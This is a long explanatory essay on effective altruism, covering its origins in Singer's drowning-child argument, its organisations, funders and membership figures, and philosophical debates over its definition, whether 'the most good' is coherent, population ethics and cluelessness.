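# Effective altruism: is it a coherent project of doing the most good, and is it a cult?

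## What is effective altruism, and who takes part in it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical project and a social movement. Its members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and try to act on the answer. The movement took shape in Oxford and the United States between about 2007 and 2011. Its members now devote money and careers to problems as different as malaria, the caging of hens and the danger that humans will lose control of artificial intelligence.

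People have argued about effective altruism for most of its existence. Philosophers ask whether "the most good" is a coherent goal. Journalists and politicians more often ask whether the movement is a cult, and did so more insistently in 2026, after a series of public warnings about AI. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP news agency article published by eNCA, reports that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families".

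### The drowning child

Levov (2026) writes in *Getting Good*, an essay about a weekend at an effective altruism conference, that most effective altruists trace their ideas to a single article. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. Britain had given £14.75 million in relief, while its share of the sunk costs of developing Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million.

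In Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) the reader walks past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in will muddy the reader's clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that the reader must wade in anyway, and Singer thinks that whoever agrees has accepted a principle with much larger consequences. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
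2. Anyone who can prevent something bad, without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving to aid agencies, at no comparable cost to themselves.
4. So they ought to give, and they do wrong if they don't.

Philosophers often call step 2 the rescue principle, and Singer offers a strong and a weak version of it. The strong version, given above, could require people to keep giving until giving one more pound would hurt them as much as it helped a refugee. The weak version requires them to give up only things with no moral significance, such as new clothes bought to look well dressed. He thinks even the weak version would fundamentally change society, because it makes giving a duty, while most people see it as generosity.

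The principle applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help. Suppose £5 from everybody would be enough. Singer argues that nobody would owe more than £5 if everybody actually gave that much. But not everybody does, so a person who gives more will prevent more suffering.

Most critics attack the rescue principle, according to *Rethinking Singer*, Luczak's (2025) review of fifty years of replies, though many others doubt that aid agencies deliver the results described in step 3. The usual complaint is that the principle demands too much. Timmerman (2015) gives a counter-example in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*. Lisa passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child. Each rescue takes five minutes, and every five minutes hackers take another $200 from her bank account, which she can stop only by leaving the ponds and going to the bank.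 The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life. If Lisa may, even once in the next eighty years, leave a child to drown so that she can keep enough money for a theatre ticket, the principle is false as it stands. Muddying a suit to save a child is a small sacrifice because people expect to make it only once, but donors to aid agencies can always find more people to save.

A sympathetic *Study Guide* to Singer's essay replies by defending the weaker version of his principle. It argues that endless small sacrifices add up to a significant one, so a sensible reading of the principle lets people keep most of their spare time and money for their own projects. That reading still demands far more than almost anyone gives. Timmerman himself is inclined to think that Lisa must rescue a great many children, so the two sides disagree more about how much people owe to strangers than about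 whether they owe them anything.

Luczak raises a different objection, that even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't establish a duty to *donate*, because a person could prevent the same suffering by campaigning, working for a charity or starting one. Singer's four steps also don't establish which charity should get the money. The people who built effective altruism took up both problems.

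### How the movement got its organisations and its name

Eight friends who worked in finance wanted to know where to donate, and found that charities published little about whether their programmes worked. They asked private foundations to share what they knew, but the foundations refused. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and founded GiveWell, according to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018). GiveWell studies charities in depth and publishes a short list of those it thinks do the most good per dollar.

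Toby Ord, a philosopher in Oxford, had decided to give away a large part of his income and found that friends wanted to do the same. He and another philosopher, William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009. Within a year it had 64 members, who had pledged a total of $21 million. REF's *Giving What We Can*, a case study written for Britain's national assessment of university research, describes its purpose at the time as fighting poverty in the developing world. In a change that reflects much of the movement's history, Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* gives a broader goal of a world without preventable suffering or existential risk.

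MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in February 2011 to advise people on careers; the name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. That year the two Oxford groups wanted to hire paid staff and needed a single charity to employ them. They also needed a word for the kind of person they wanted to recruit, whom they had half-jokingly called a "super-hardcore do-gooder". The words considered for the charity's name included "rational", "optimal" and "evidence-based" as alternatives to "effective", and "utilitarian" as an alternative to "altruist". *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) records that seventeen people, all of whom it lists, chose the name Centre for Effective Altruism on 3 December 2011.

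The founders had meant the name "Effective Altruism" for a legal entity that the public would hardly notice. The name spread slowly. In March 2012, the blogger Jeff Kaufman was still choosing between "Smart Giving" and "Effective Giving" in *A Name for a Movement?*. By February 2013, he had added that the community had settled on "Effective Altruism".

### Causes, careers and the long-term future

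Members use the term *cause area* for a broad problem that money or work can be directed at. Most of their effort goes into three. Global health and development covers cheap measures against disease and poverty, such as insecticide-treated bednets. Farmed animal welfare includes campaigns to get hens out of cages and, more recently, work on shrimp. Work on existential risk aims to prevent human extinction, or any other disaster from which humanity's prospects would never recover, and much of it concerns AI and engineered pandemics.

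*Cause neutrality* is supposed to hold this list together. It means being willing to work on whichever problem allows the most good, regardless of personal attachment. A woman who funds cancer research because cancer killed her father is not being cause-neutral, even if she picks an excellent laboratory.

A safe bet can be compared with a long shot by *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives then counts the same as saving a thousand for certain. This reasoning leads many members towards *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the chief one. *History of EA*, a page on the movement's forum, lists a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "astronomical waste" as an influence. Bostrom argues that if humanity could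 one day settle other star systems, future people would vastly outnumber those now alive. Delay in settling them would prevent an enormous number of happy lives, and extinction would prevent them all, so even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction has a huge expected value.

Members act on these ideas with their money and their jobs. The best-known commitment is Giving What We Can's pledge, a public promise to give at least 10 per cent of one's income to effective charities for life. Some go further by *earning to give*, which means taking a well-paid job, often in finance or technology, to donate much of the salary. The most famous person to do this was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Many others work for charities, think tanks, governments or AI companies.

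The rationalist community is separate from effective altruism, though outsiders often confuse the two. It grew up around the blog LessWrong, where people write about how to reason well and about the dangers of AI. The two groups share many readers, many friendships and some worries about AI, and programmers built the Effective Altruism Forum on LessWrong's code. But rationalists don't have to give to charity, and many people who donate bednets have never visited LessWrong.

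### Who runs it and who pays for it

Nobody leads effective altruism, and it has no official spokesperson. eNCA describes the Centre for Effective Altruism as supporting the movement without directing it. The Centre runs the main conferences, the online forum, the newsletter and the introductory website, helps student groups, and teaches courses. In July 2025 it took over EA Funds, which collects donations and makes grants. The Centre spent $21.8 million in 2025 and ended the year with 66 core staff, according to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026).

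The Centre for Effective Altruism has no authority over GiveWell. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours have both left Effective Ventures, the charity that they and the Centre were once part of. The Centre was still part of it in early 2026 and planned to leave by the middle of the year. The Centre has no formal power to direct the movement, but it wants an active role in guiding it. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, describes its role as stewardship, which includes "setting and steering towards common goals". The Centre also decides who may attend the main conferences.

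The largest source of money is one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy's *About Us* page names them as its main funders and describes its origin as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell. An editor's note on Karnofsky's *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* (2012) explains that this grant-maker began as GiveWell Labs and is now Coefficient Giving. The Centre for Effective Altruism lists "overdependence on a single funder" among the risks it wants to reduce.

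### Who counts as taking part

Effective altruism has no membership roll, so any count depends on what qualifies as taking part. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* reports several levels of involvement. In 2025 about 58,000 people took at least one small step with the Centre's programmes, which could be as little as viewing three pages of its website. About 10,000 did something more sustained, such as finishing a course. Some 4,900 had begun to take substantial action, and an estimated 2,700 held jobs that the Centre classed as high-impact. These figures leave out people who give but never use the Centre's programmes.

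Conference attendance is easier to check. The Centre's main events, EA Global, drew 2,943 different people in 2025, up from 2,294 in 2024, and the EAGx conferences drew 3,238. At the New York conference in October 2025, 41 people took the lifetime pledge and 37 took a trial version.

Pledges give the firmest count because people sign them. MacAskill put the number at over 3,500 in 2019. It reached 10,000 in August 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025), and the counter on its *The 🔸10% Pledge* page has since shown 11,153. About 1,100 people signed during 2025, and Giving What We Can aims for roughly 1,500 in 2026, according to its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026).

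Giving What We Can's pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024, an average of roughly $5,000 each. The organization says it records over $80 million a year in donations from about 20,000 people, counting pledgers and other donors together. GiveWell paid out far more, about $397 million in its 2024 financial year.

Some people who hold effective altruist ideas reject the label. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was by many accounts a key figure in the movement's early days but now distances himself from it. Others call themselves "EA-adjacent". A staff member at the Centre mocked this habit in an April Fools' post, which became one of the most upvoted in the forum's history. One job applicant told the staff member that she had been reluctant to put EA on her CV until she read the post.

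### An aim, a body of conclusions and a group of people

People use the name "effective altruism" for at least three things, often within one argument. It can mean the aim of finding out how to do the most good and acting on the findings. MacAskill defines this aim without reference to any particular cause or charity, though philosophers dispute how neutral his definition is. The name can also mean what members currently believe after pursuing the aim, such as that bednets are an unusually good use of money, or that the risk of extinction deserves a large share of their effort. Finally, it can mean the people themselves, along with their conferences, funders and failings.

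A criticism of one may not apply to the others. If the forecasts of AI catastrophe turn out to be badly wrong, members will have made a serious mistake, but someone else could pursue the same aim without making it. Bankman-Fried's fraud is a reason to doubt the judgement of the people who trusted him, but it doesn't make bednets any less effective at stopping mosquitoes. If there is no such thing as "the most good", even kind and honest members are confused about what they are doing, but the children who slept under the nets are no worse off.

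Defenders can abuse this distinction by answering every complaint about money or conduct with an appeal to the aim, which makes the movement impossible to criticise. The three may also be linked. For example, the aim might help to cause the conduct if trying to maximise the good tempts people to break promises. Showing this would require evidence about how members behave as well as an argument about maximising.

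## Is effective altruism a moral claim or only a question?

Many effective altruists describe effective altruism as a project built around the question of how to do the most good. A project can't be true or false the way a moral claim can, so they think critics who try to refute it have misunderstood what it is. MacAskill (2017), in *Effective Altruism*, compares it to science, which is an activity and not a particular list of findings. Whether this reply works depends on how one defines effective altruism. No definition is official, but MacAskill's 2019 definition comes closest, since it is a more exact version of the Centre for Effective Altruism's own.

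### MacAskill's definition

MacAskill designed his definition of effective altruism to match what members already did and to be usable by people with very different moral views. He wasn't trying to discover a truth about morality. The definition has two parts. The first is research, which means using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money, time or other resources. The second is action, which means using the findings to try to improve the world.

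He gives the definition four properties. It is *non-normative*, meaning it makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. It is *maximising*, but only about how well people use the resources they have already set aside for doing good, not how much they set aside. It is *science-aligned* in a loose sense. Randomised trials count as evidence, but so do surveys, theoretical models and plain argument, since no trial could measure the probability that humans will go extinct in the next two centuries.

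Finally, it is *tentatively impartial and welfarist*, meaning that good consists in wellbeing and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. On MacAskill's precise version, two worlds with the same finite set of individuals are equally good if everyone in one can be paired with someone in the other, not necessarily the same person, who is exactly as well off, with nobody left over. *Effective Altruism*, an encyclopaedia entry by MacAskill and Pummer (2020), gives an example. In one world Anya has 1 unit of wellbeing, Basilio has 10 and Chloe has 100. In the other Chloe has 1, Anya has 10 and Basilio has 100. These worlds are equally good, regardless of anything else about the three people.

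This condition rules out some common views. Anyone who thinks that the wellbeing of Britons matters more than that of Kenyans must reject it, and so must anyone who values rainforests for their own sake, because two worlds with identical wellbeing might differ in their rainforests. But utilitarians and egalitarians can both accept MacAskill's condition. If Anya, Basilio and Chloe had 37 units each, the total would still be 111, and a utilitarian would call that world exactly as good as the other two, while an egalitarian would call it better. The condition also doesn't cover worlds with different numbers of people, so it can't settle how much it matters whether future generations exist.

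MacAskill restricts "the good" in this way because otherwise white supremacists who efficiently pursued their own idea of the good could count as effective altruists. He calls the restriction tentative because he thinks the best ways to promote wellbeing are currently roughly the same as the best ways to promote the good, whatever else the good includes. If members came to think otherwise, he would change the definition.

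Part of MacAskill's case rests on a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders. Eighty per cent of them opposed including any duty to make sacrifices in the definition of effective altruism, and 12.5 per cent wanted one. Seventy per cent wanted the definition to be non-normative altogether, and 20 per cent disagreed. They were more divided on impartial welfarism, with 52.5 per cent for including it and 25 per cent against. MacAskill doesn't say how many leaders answered, though the percentages would fit a group of forty.

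The votes were about how to use a phrase. A leader could believe that everyone in a rich country has a duty to give and still vote to leave duty out of the definition because it puts people off. MacAskill gives recruitment as one of his own reasons for leaving it out. Giving What We Can tried presenting its pledge as an obligation and as an opportunity, and found that "opportunity" worked much better.

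Suppose Margaret, a well-paid solicitor, gives £2,000 a year to her town's library and nothing to anyone else. On MacAskill's definition she isn't taking part in effective altruism, since she has never asked where the money would do the most good. Carefully researching which books the library most needs wouldn't change that, because she would still be choosing the library out of attachment. But not taking part doesn't mean she is doing anything wrong, any more than not doing chemistry would.

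### Singer's version and the charge of utilitarianism

Peter Singer, whose drowning child example inspired much of the movement, has described effective altruism in a way that does make Margaret fall short. In a 2015 passage that MacAskill quotes, Singer bases it on the idea that we *should* do the most good we can. He writes that a minimally acceptable ethical life uses a substantial part of our spare resources to make the world better, and a fully ethical life "involves doing the most good we can". Margaret might reach the minimum if £2,000 is a large part of what she can spare, but she isn't living a fully ethical life if the money could do more good elsewhere. Singer has also endorsed a neutral definition much like MacAskill's, as Brian Berkey points out in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*.

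The fully ethical life Singer describes looks much like the one a utilitarian would recommend. Utilitarians hold that an act is right only if no other available act would produce more wellbeing. Critics often describe effective altruism as utilitarianism under a new name. MacAskill and Pummer call this a "category mistake", because utilitarianism is a theory of right and wrong, while effective altruism is a project.

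MacAskill also lists substantive differences between effective altruism and utilitarianism. Utilitarians think that people must give up their own interests whenever others would gain more, and effective altruism has no such rule. Utilitarians will break a promise if doing so produces more wellbeing overall, while effective altruists are supposed to respect *side constraints*, limits that nobody may break even to do more good. Effective altruists may also think that equality matters, or that wellbeing isn't the only good thing. MacAskill's two-part definition from 2019 doesn't mention side constraints, though. He and Pummer added "without violating constraints" a year later, after conceding that a person who always tried to do the most good might otherwise have to steal, lie or neglect her family.

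Whatever the definition allows, most members lean towards consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes alone. In a 2017 community survey, 52.8 per cent said they leaned towards utilitarianism, and another 12.6 per cent chose some other form of consequentialism. Fewer than one in ten chose virtue ethics or deontology, which centre on character and on duties. MacAskill doubts that everyone understood the terms, because he met one respondent who thought "utilitarianism" covered any theory that can be written as a utility function.

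The most recent comparable figure is from 2019, when Rethink Charity found that 80.7 per cent of 2,513 respondents identified with consequentialism, mostly the utilitarian kind. *Just say no to utilitarianism*, a critical post on the movement's forum, puts the utilitarian share that year at 70 per cent. The apparent rise since 2017 may not be real, because a quarter of the 2017 respondents had no opinion or didn't know the terms, and about 88 per cent of the rest were already consequentialists. Neither survey used a random sample.

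So MacAskill is right that one can be an effective altruist without being a utilitarian, but few members who hold a moral theory hold a different one. Impartial concern for strangers clearly doesn't require utilitarianism, though. *Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism* compared effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public. Both groups of altruists scored higher than the public on impartial beneficence, the willingness to help anyone regardless of who they are, but the effective altruists endorsed utilitarian principles more strongly than the organ donors did.

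### Why a question isn't enough

MacAskill's definition makes effective altruism very hard to reject. Almost everyone thinks that other people's wellbeing matters to some extent, and so has some reason to want to know how best to promote it. But a definition that almost everyone can accept explains little of what effective altruists do. People don't pledge a tenth of their income for life just because they find a question interesting. They also have to believe, for example, that a stranger's child matters as much as a neighbour's, or that people who don't exist yet have a claim on their money.

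Defenders therefore face a dilemma. If effective altruism is only the question of how to do the most good, critics can't refute it, but that question isn't what motivates its members. If it includes the beliefs that do motivate them, reasonable people can reject it.

MacAskill considered defining effective altruism as the claim that everyone has some reason to do as much good as possible, but he found that claim too weak to be interesting. He thinks the movement is distinctive because it focuses on the question of how to do the most good and because of the conclusions its members reach. But nobody can reach those conclusions without moral premises, and many members hold stronger premises than the definition he settled on contains. In the 2017 survey, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism more as a duty and 37.7 per cent more as an opportunity. Two years earlier, when respondents could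 choose both, 42 per cent did so and another 21 per cent chose obligation alone.

Members' more specific beliefs are correlated with the causes they prioritise. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Julie Pedersen and David Moss analysed about 1,850 responses and found that people who put the very long-term future first tended to rank AI risk higher and global health lower. People who thought ants might well feel pain gave animal welfare a higher priority. But respondents were divided about the long-term future, so a definition that included longtermism would exclude many of the people it was meant to describe.

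MacAskill and Pummer would reply that arguing about such beliefs is part of the project. That's fair for beliefs members do argue about, but less convincing for the ones they seldom question. MacAskill himself thinks the community is unlikely, in the foreseeable future, to fund art or biodiversity for its own sake, or to correct an injustice when some other act would do more good. These questions are officially open, but members have mostly settled them in practice.

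A moral claim could resolve this if it were strong enough to explain how members behave and modest enough for people with very different moral views to accept. Berkey, Pummer and Richard Yetter Chappell have each proposed one.

### A duty to give something

Berkey starts from what effective altruists do, including whom they criticise. They disapprove of people who spend heavily on luxuries, and of donors who favour rich universities or the local opera house. He traces this to three core commitments:

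- People's needs and interests give us strong reasons to act.
- Everyone's needs and interests matter equally, wherever they live.
- We should decide how to help on the basis of the best evidence we can get at a reasonable cost.

Berkey then adds that well-off people have a duty to contribute to effective efforts, whether they want to or not. Without such a duty, effective altruists would have no grounds for criticising a rich man who spends everything on himself. Berkey is also puzzled by the idea of a social movement whose members regard its values as optional. He thinks such a group is closer to a social club, and he can't imagine that anyone committed to the civil rights movement thought of it that way.

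He leaves the size of the duty vague. A multi-millionaire who gives away a tenth of one per cent of her income doesn't qualify, however well she chooses where to give it. People have to live by a serious commitment to everyone's equal importance, which will cost the well-off much more than a trivial amount. They may still believe in inviolable rights, give priority to the worst off, and spend a good deal on their own children.

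Margaret fails Berkey's test because she owes something to causes that do far more good than her library. Once she has given them that, she can give the library as much as she likes. But if she thinks the readers in her town have at least as strong a claim on *all* her donations as children at risk of malaria, she isn't an effective altruist.

Berkey's account describes the movement better than MacAskill's definition does, since it accounts for the criticism and for the many members who speak of duty. But it will not appeal to everyone. Berkey accepts that many people reject equal concern for foreigners, and his account implies that the 37.7 per cent who saw effective altruism as an opportunity misunderstood their own movement. He expects arguments about duty to attract at least some recruits. Giving What We Can's experience is evidence against this, though only anecdotal.

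### A duty to give well, for those who give

Theron Pummer, MacAskill's co-author on the encyclopaedia entry, tries to avoid claims about how much people must give. In *Whether and Where to Give*, he assumes that it's often permissible to keep one's money, and asks whether it is then also permissible to give it to any charity one likes. He has asked at least three hundred people this question, and about half found it plausible that giving to any charity is permissible.

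Pummer argues against it with a case about two runaway trains. One is about to kill one person and the other is about to kill a hundred. You can stop either train, but not both, by putting your arm on the track, and you'll lose the arm. Nobody could blame you for refusing. But if you give up your arm, it seems wrong to save the one person when the same sacrifice could have saved the hundred. Pummer draws the general principle that it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative if the alternative would require no greater sacrifice from you and other things are equal.

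The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that, on this view, the only person who did any good is also the only one who did wrong. Pummer replies that whether an act is wrong can depend on the alternatives. Losing an arm to save one person would be fine if no other rescue were possible, but it is wrong if the rescuer deliberately refuses to save a hundred people by losing the same arm.

Whether the principle applies to Margaret depends on why she gives to the library. If she gives because a leaflet came through her door, and would just as happily have supported something else, she acts wrongly in choosing the library over a much better charity, even though she could have kept the £2,000 without doing wrong. If she learned to read in that library and loves it, giving elsewhere would be a sacrifice, and the principle in its basic form no longer applies.

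Berkey complains that this excuses most of the donors whom effective altruists want to persuade. That's true of the basic form, but Pummer defends a stronger one. Suppose that saving the hundred would mean losing your arm and also getting a mild sore throat. It still seems wrong to save the one instead. So a slight preference for the library wouldn't excuse Margaret, and Pummer suspects that even a moderate setback to her personal projects wouldn't if the difference in good were large. He mentions an often-cited comparison in which $40,000 pays either to train one guide dog in the United States or to restore the sight of two thousand people with trachoma.

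Pummer's argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, and it implies that some real donations are wrong. But a person who gives nothing never breaks his rule, so the rule can't explain why thousands of people have promised to give a tenth of their income.

### An ideal without blame

Chappell's answer is beneficentrism, the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be one of the central projects of a person's life. He coined the name in *Beneficentrism*, a 2021 post on his blog *Philosophy, et cetera*. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) calls the view "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". A beneficentrist can still believe in rights, special duties to her family, and a life with many other pursuits.

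This is a moral claim. Chappell holds that taking part is morally better than not taking part, though he doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to do so. He compares it to choosing among acts that all go beyond the call of duty. Some are still better than others, and someone who picks a lesser one has made a kind of mistake, but not one that others are entitled to criticise. The exception is spending so wasteful that criticism may be fair. On this view, Margaret has done something good but hasn't made the general welfare a central project. She could do better, but it would generally be unreasonable to criticise her for that.

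Even this modest ideal has opponents. In 2016 Goldring, the chief executive of Oxfam GB, thought it would be wrong to apply effective altruism to all the charity's programmes, because it might mean abandoning children in South Sudan, where schooling costs more than in Bangladesh. Chappell answers that a charity with a limited budget abandons somebody whatever it does. If it teaches 100 children in South Sudan when the same money would have taught 1,000 in Bangladesh, it leaves 900 more children without schooling. He is right about the arithmetic, but Goldring might still think that the children who are hardest to reach have a special claim, in which case the two disagree about fairness.

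Another critic thinks we owe help to family, friends, co-workers and perhaps neighbours, and that helping anyone else is admirable but optional. Margaret might well agree. But when Chappell played down obligation in his reply, the critic found little left to object to (*In defence of moral laxity*, Love of All Wisdom, 2024).

Beneficentrism is ­the easiest of the three proposals to accept, partly because it is so vague about how much a central project involves.

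The American journalist Matt Yglesias endorsed it in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Matt Yglesias on morality* (2025), but he took it to allow him to care more about his fellow citizens than about people on the other side of the world. If Margaret reads it the same way, she can make helping others a central project of her life and still spend most of the money in her own town. To conclude that she should fund malaria nets instead, she would also have to accept that strangers abroad count for as much as her neighbours, at least when she gives to charity. MacAskill includes that premise as a working assumption and Berkey as a core commitment. It is the premise that people who care about doing good are most likely to reject.

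## Is there such a thing as "the most good"?

MacAskill, Berkey, Pummer and Chappell disagree about whether anyone has a duty to do the most good, but they all assume that the phrase means something. The philosopher Alice Crary thinks it doesn't, at least as effective altruists use it. If she is right, there is no fact about which charity does the most good, so evidence could not settle the question.

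### Crary's argument

*Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary, 2021) draws on a group of women who did philosophy at Oxford during and after the Second World War, including Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. They doubted that people always see the world more accurately when they set aside their feelings and values. Foot's account of courage, explained in an interview with her called *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve, 2009), helps to explain why. She thought that courage meant sticking to a good aim in the face of known danger. On this view, an observer who didn't know which aims are good could know every physical fact about a battle and still not be able to tell which acts were courageous.

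Crary's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Values are part of the social world, but only someone with a developed moral sensibility can see them. Nobody can see them from a neutral position.
2. An act is right if it responds justly to the situation. Sometimes that means promoting other people's wellbeing, and sometimes it means something else, such as giving people their due.
3. Benevolence aims at other people's wellbeing, so a benevolent person can sensibly talk about good states of affairs. But benevolence is only one part of morality.
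4. When it is right to do something other than promote wellbeing, the result is not morally worse for it.
5. So no standard outside morality ranks whole states of affairs, and it makes no sense to judge every act by whether it does "the most good".

The third step comes from Foot's 1985 article "Utilitarianism and the Virtues". A fall in house prices is good for buyers and bad for sellers, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to call it simply good. A benevolent person can still say it's a good thing that a flood missed a town, because she wants the people there to live. Foot's point about this benevolent aim, in words Crary quotes, is that "we have found this end within morality, forming part of it". Someone deciding whether to repay a debt asks what she owes, without considering which state of affairs would be best. Foot told Voorhoeve that she "couldn't get [her] feet on the ground"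 with the concept of the best state of affairs.

The fourth step is the most radical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, Foot thought it wrong to withhold a life-saving drug from one patient so that his organs could save five others. Many people who agree would say that letting him die would do more good, but that a side constraint forbids it. On Crary's account, however, a doctor who treats him has brought about the morally best result.

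Crary argues that people who try to judge from no particular point of view lose the ability to see what matters, and then rely on whatever moral position they already favoured. Effective altruists often hear this as the complaint, associated with Bernard Williams, that impartial morality asks people to give up too much of what makes their lives their own. They reply that this complaint is self-indulgent when other people's lives are at stake. Crary thinks this reply misses her point.

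### Can benevolence rank its own options?

Crary's argument depends on a disputed view of value. She accepts that it has force only if one rejects an abstract picture of reason that many of her colleagues take for granted. She adds that her opponents' arguments aren't obviously better. That may be true, but if the two sides' arguments are equally good, effective altruists have reason to doubt their project but not to give it up. And even if only people with a trained moral sensibility can detect values, those people might still be able to rank them, as judges with trained ears rank the pianists in a competition.

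Comparing two ways of helping doesn't require a view from nowhere either. In another of Foot's cases, a hospital has enough of a drug either to cure one patient or to save five others who have a milder form of the same fatal illness. Foot thinks the doctors may give it to the five. They violate nobody's rights, and their question is one of benevolence. Choosing malaria nets over a charity that saves fewer children for the same money is much more like this case than like the organ case. So Crary's third step is compatible with the idea that one donation does more good than another, provided that both are acts of benevolence.

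Crary's argument is a bigger problem for the idea of "the most good" when the options matter for different reasons. Suppose a donor can pay either for bed nets or for a lawsuit by families whose river a mining company has poisoned. Crary could say that the company owes the families compensation, and that this matters for reasons that have little to do with how much happier the money would make them.

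Chappell suggests that people who put justice first could compromise by meeting their special obligations and then doing as much good as they can. That works if the donor owns the mine, but if she had no part in the poisoning, she has no special obligation to meet and still has to decide how much somebody else's claim to justice matters compared with a child's life. Under MacAskill's definition, she would count only the wellbeing.

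Chappell has also replied to an essay that Crary wrote with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen, which holds that the movement's metrics can't capture long-standing structural injustice. He asks why the harms of racism should be impossible to estimate when the harms of human extinction are not. This is a good answer to a complaint about measurement. But if Crary is right that some claims of justice don't depend on wellbeing at all, a better estimate of wellbeing won't help. (Her complaint that the movement neglects political institutions is a separate one.)

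I think Crary can establish at most that no single ranking of outcomes settles every moral question. Effective altruists could accept that and go on comparing charities. But even a purely benevolent person will face three difficulties in ranking outcomes.

### Goods with no common measure

Suppose a charity can either restore one woman's sight or cure one man of severe depression. To many people, neither option would seem better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. But if the woman also received £10 with her treatment, most people who couldn't choose before still couldn't, which suggests that the options were never equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

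Sceptics reply that the hesitation shows only ignorance. Perhaps curing the depression is slightly better and nobody knows it. The test can't rule this out, because people would hesitate in the same way whether they didn't know the ranking or there was none. Either way, a donor faces much the same practical problem, since she has no agreed rate at which to trade sight for relief from depression. Health economists have scales that supply such a rate, but somebody had to choose the weights. Crary quotes the philosopher Avram Hiller, who writes that consequentialists have never reached a consensus on the relative weights of *any* set of values.

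### Is it good to create new lives?

Many of the movement's largest decisions affect how many people will exist. MacAskill's definition leaves open how to judge such cases, and theories of the good disagree about even the simple ones.

Suppose a world has 1,000 people with 80 units of wellbeing each, and we could add another 1,000 people with 60 units each without affecting anyone else. People who care about total wellbeing would call this an improvement, because the total would rise from 80,000 to 140,000, while people who care about the average would call it a change for the worse, because the average would fall from 80 to 70. Others think an outcome can only be better if it is better for somebody who would have existed anyway. They see no improvement, because the original 1,000 people gain nothing.

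All three views have consequences that are hard to believe:

- **The total view** prefers 100,000 people with 1 unit each to 1,000 people with 80, because 100,000 is more than 80,000. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion".
- **The average view** has what philosophers call the "sadistic conclusion", which Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives as a reason to doubt it. If we add ten people in torment, at minus 50 units each, to the original world, the average falls only to about 78.7. That is higher than 70, so on this view it's better to add ten lives of pure suffering than 1,000 good ones.
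- **The view that new lives are neutral** has trouble with consistency. Suppose that adding Tom with 60 units is exactly as good as not adding him, and so is adding him with 70. Then Tom's having 60 must be exactly as good as his having 70, which is plainly false. Defenders can escape by saying that adding Tom is *incommensurable* with not adding him, but then they have to accept gaps in the ranking.

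The choice of view can change the estimated value of the same work by a factor of more than a million. Mogensen cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who uses the total view and a conservative estimate of the future population. On these assumptions, cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If new lives are neutral, only the eight billion or so people alive today count, and the same cut is worth about 80 lives.

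### Cluelessness

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that the aim of producing good consequences gives us almost no guidance. He reasoned that if we judge acts by their consequences, we have to count all of them, until the end of time. We can foresee only a tiny fraction, and the rest probably matter far more. Mogensen introduces this argument with a story that a German priest, Max Tremmel, used to tell about his predecessor, Johann Kühberger. According to Tremmel, Kühberger said he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

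This applies to nearly everything we do, not only to dramatic acts like rescuing a future dictator, as Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016). Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. You both get home slightly later, and you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who does different things all her life and has different descendants. These differences will almost certainly matter more than the benefit to the old lady.

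We can't count on the good and bad surprises to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each make the world one unit better or worse, with equal probability, their sum will on average be about 80 units from zero. With a million effects, it will be about 800. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will *actually* turn out better than another.

But people can choose by expected value instead of actual outcomes, and then the unforeseeable effects do cancel out. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, which leaves only the foreseeable benefit to the old lady.

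Lenman anticipated this reply. The reply relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. This principle can contradict itself. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that its cover is a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability of red is a half. If they are red, blue, green, yellow and so on, it is much lower.

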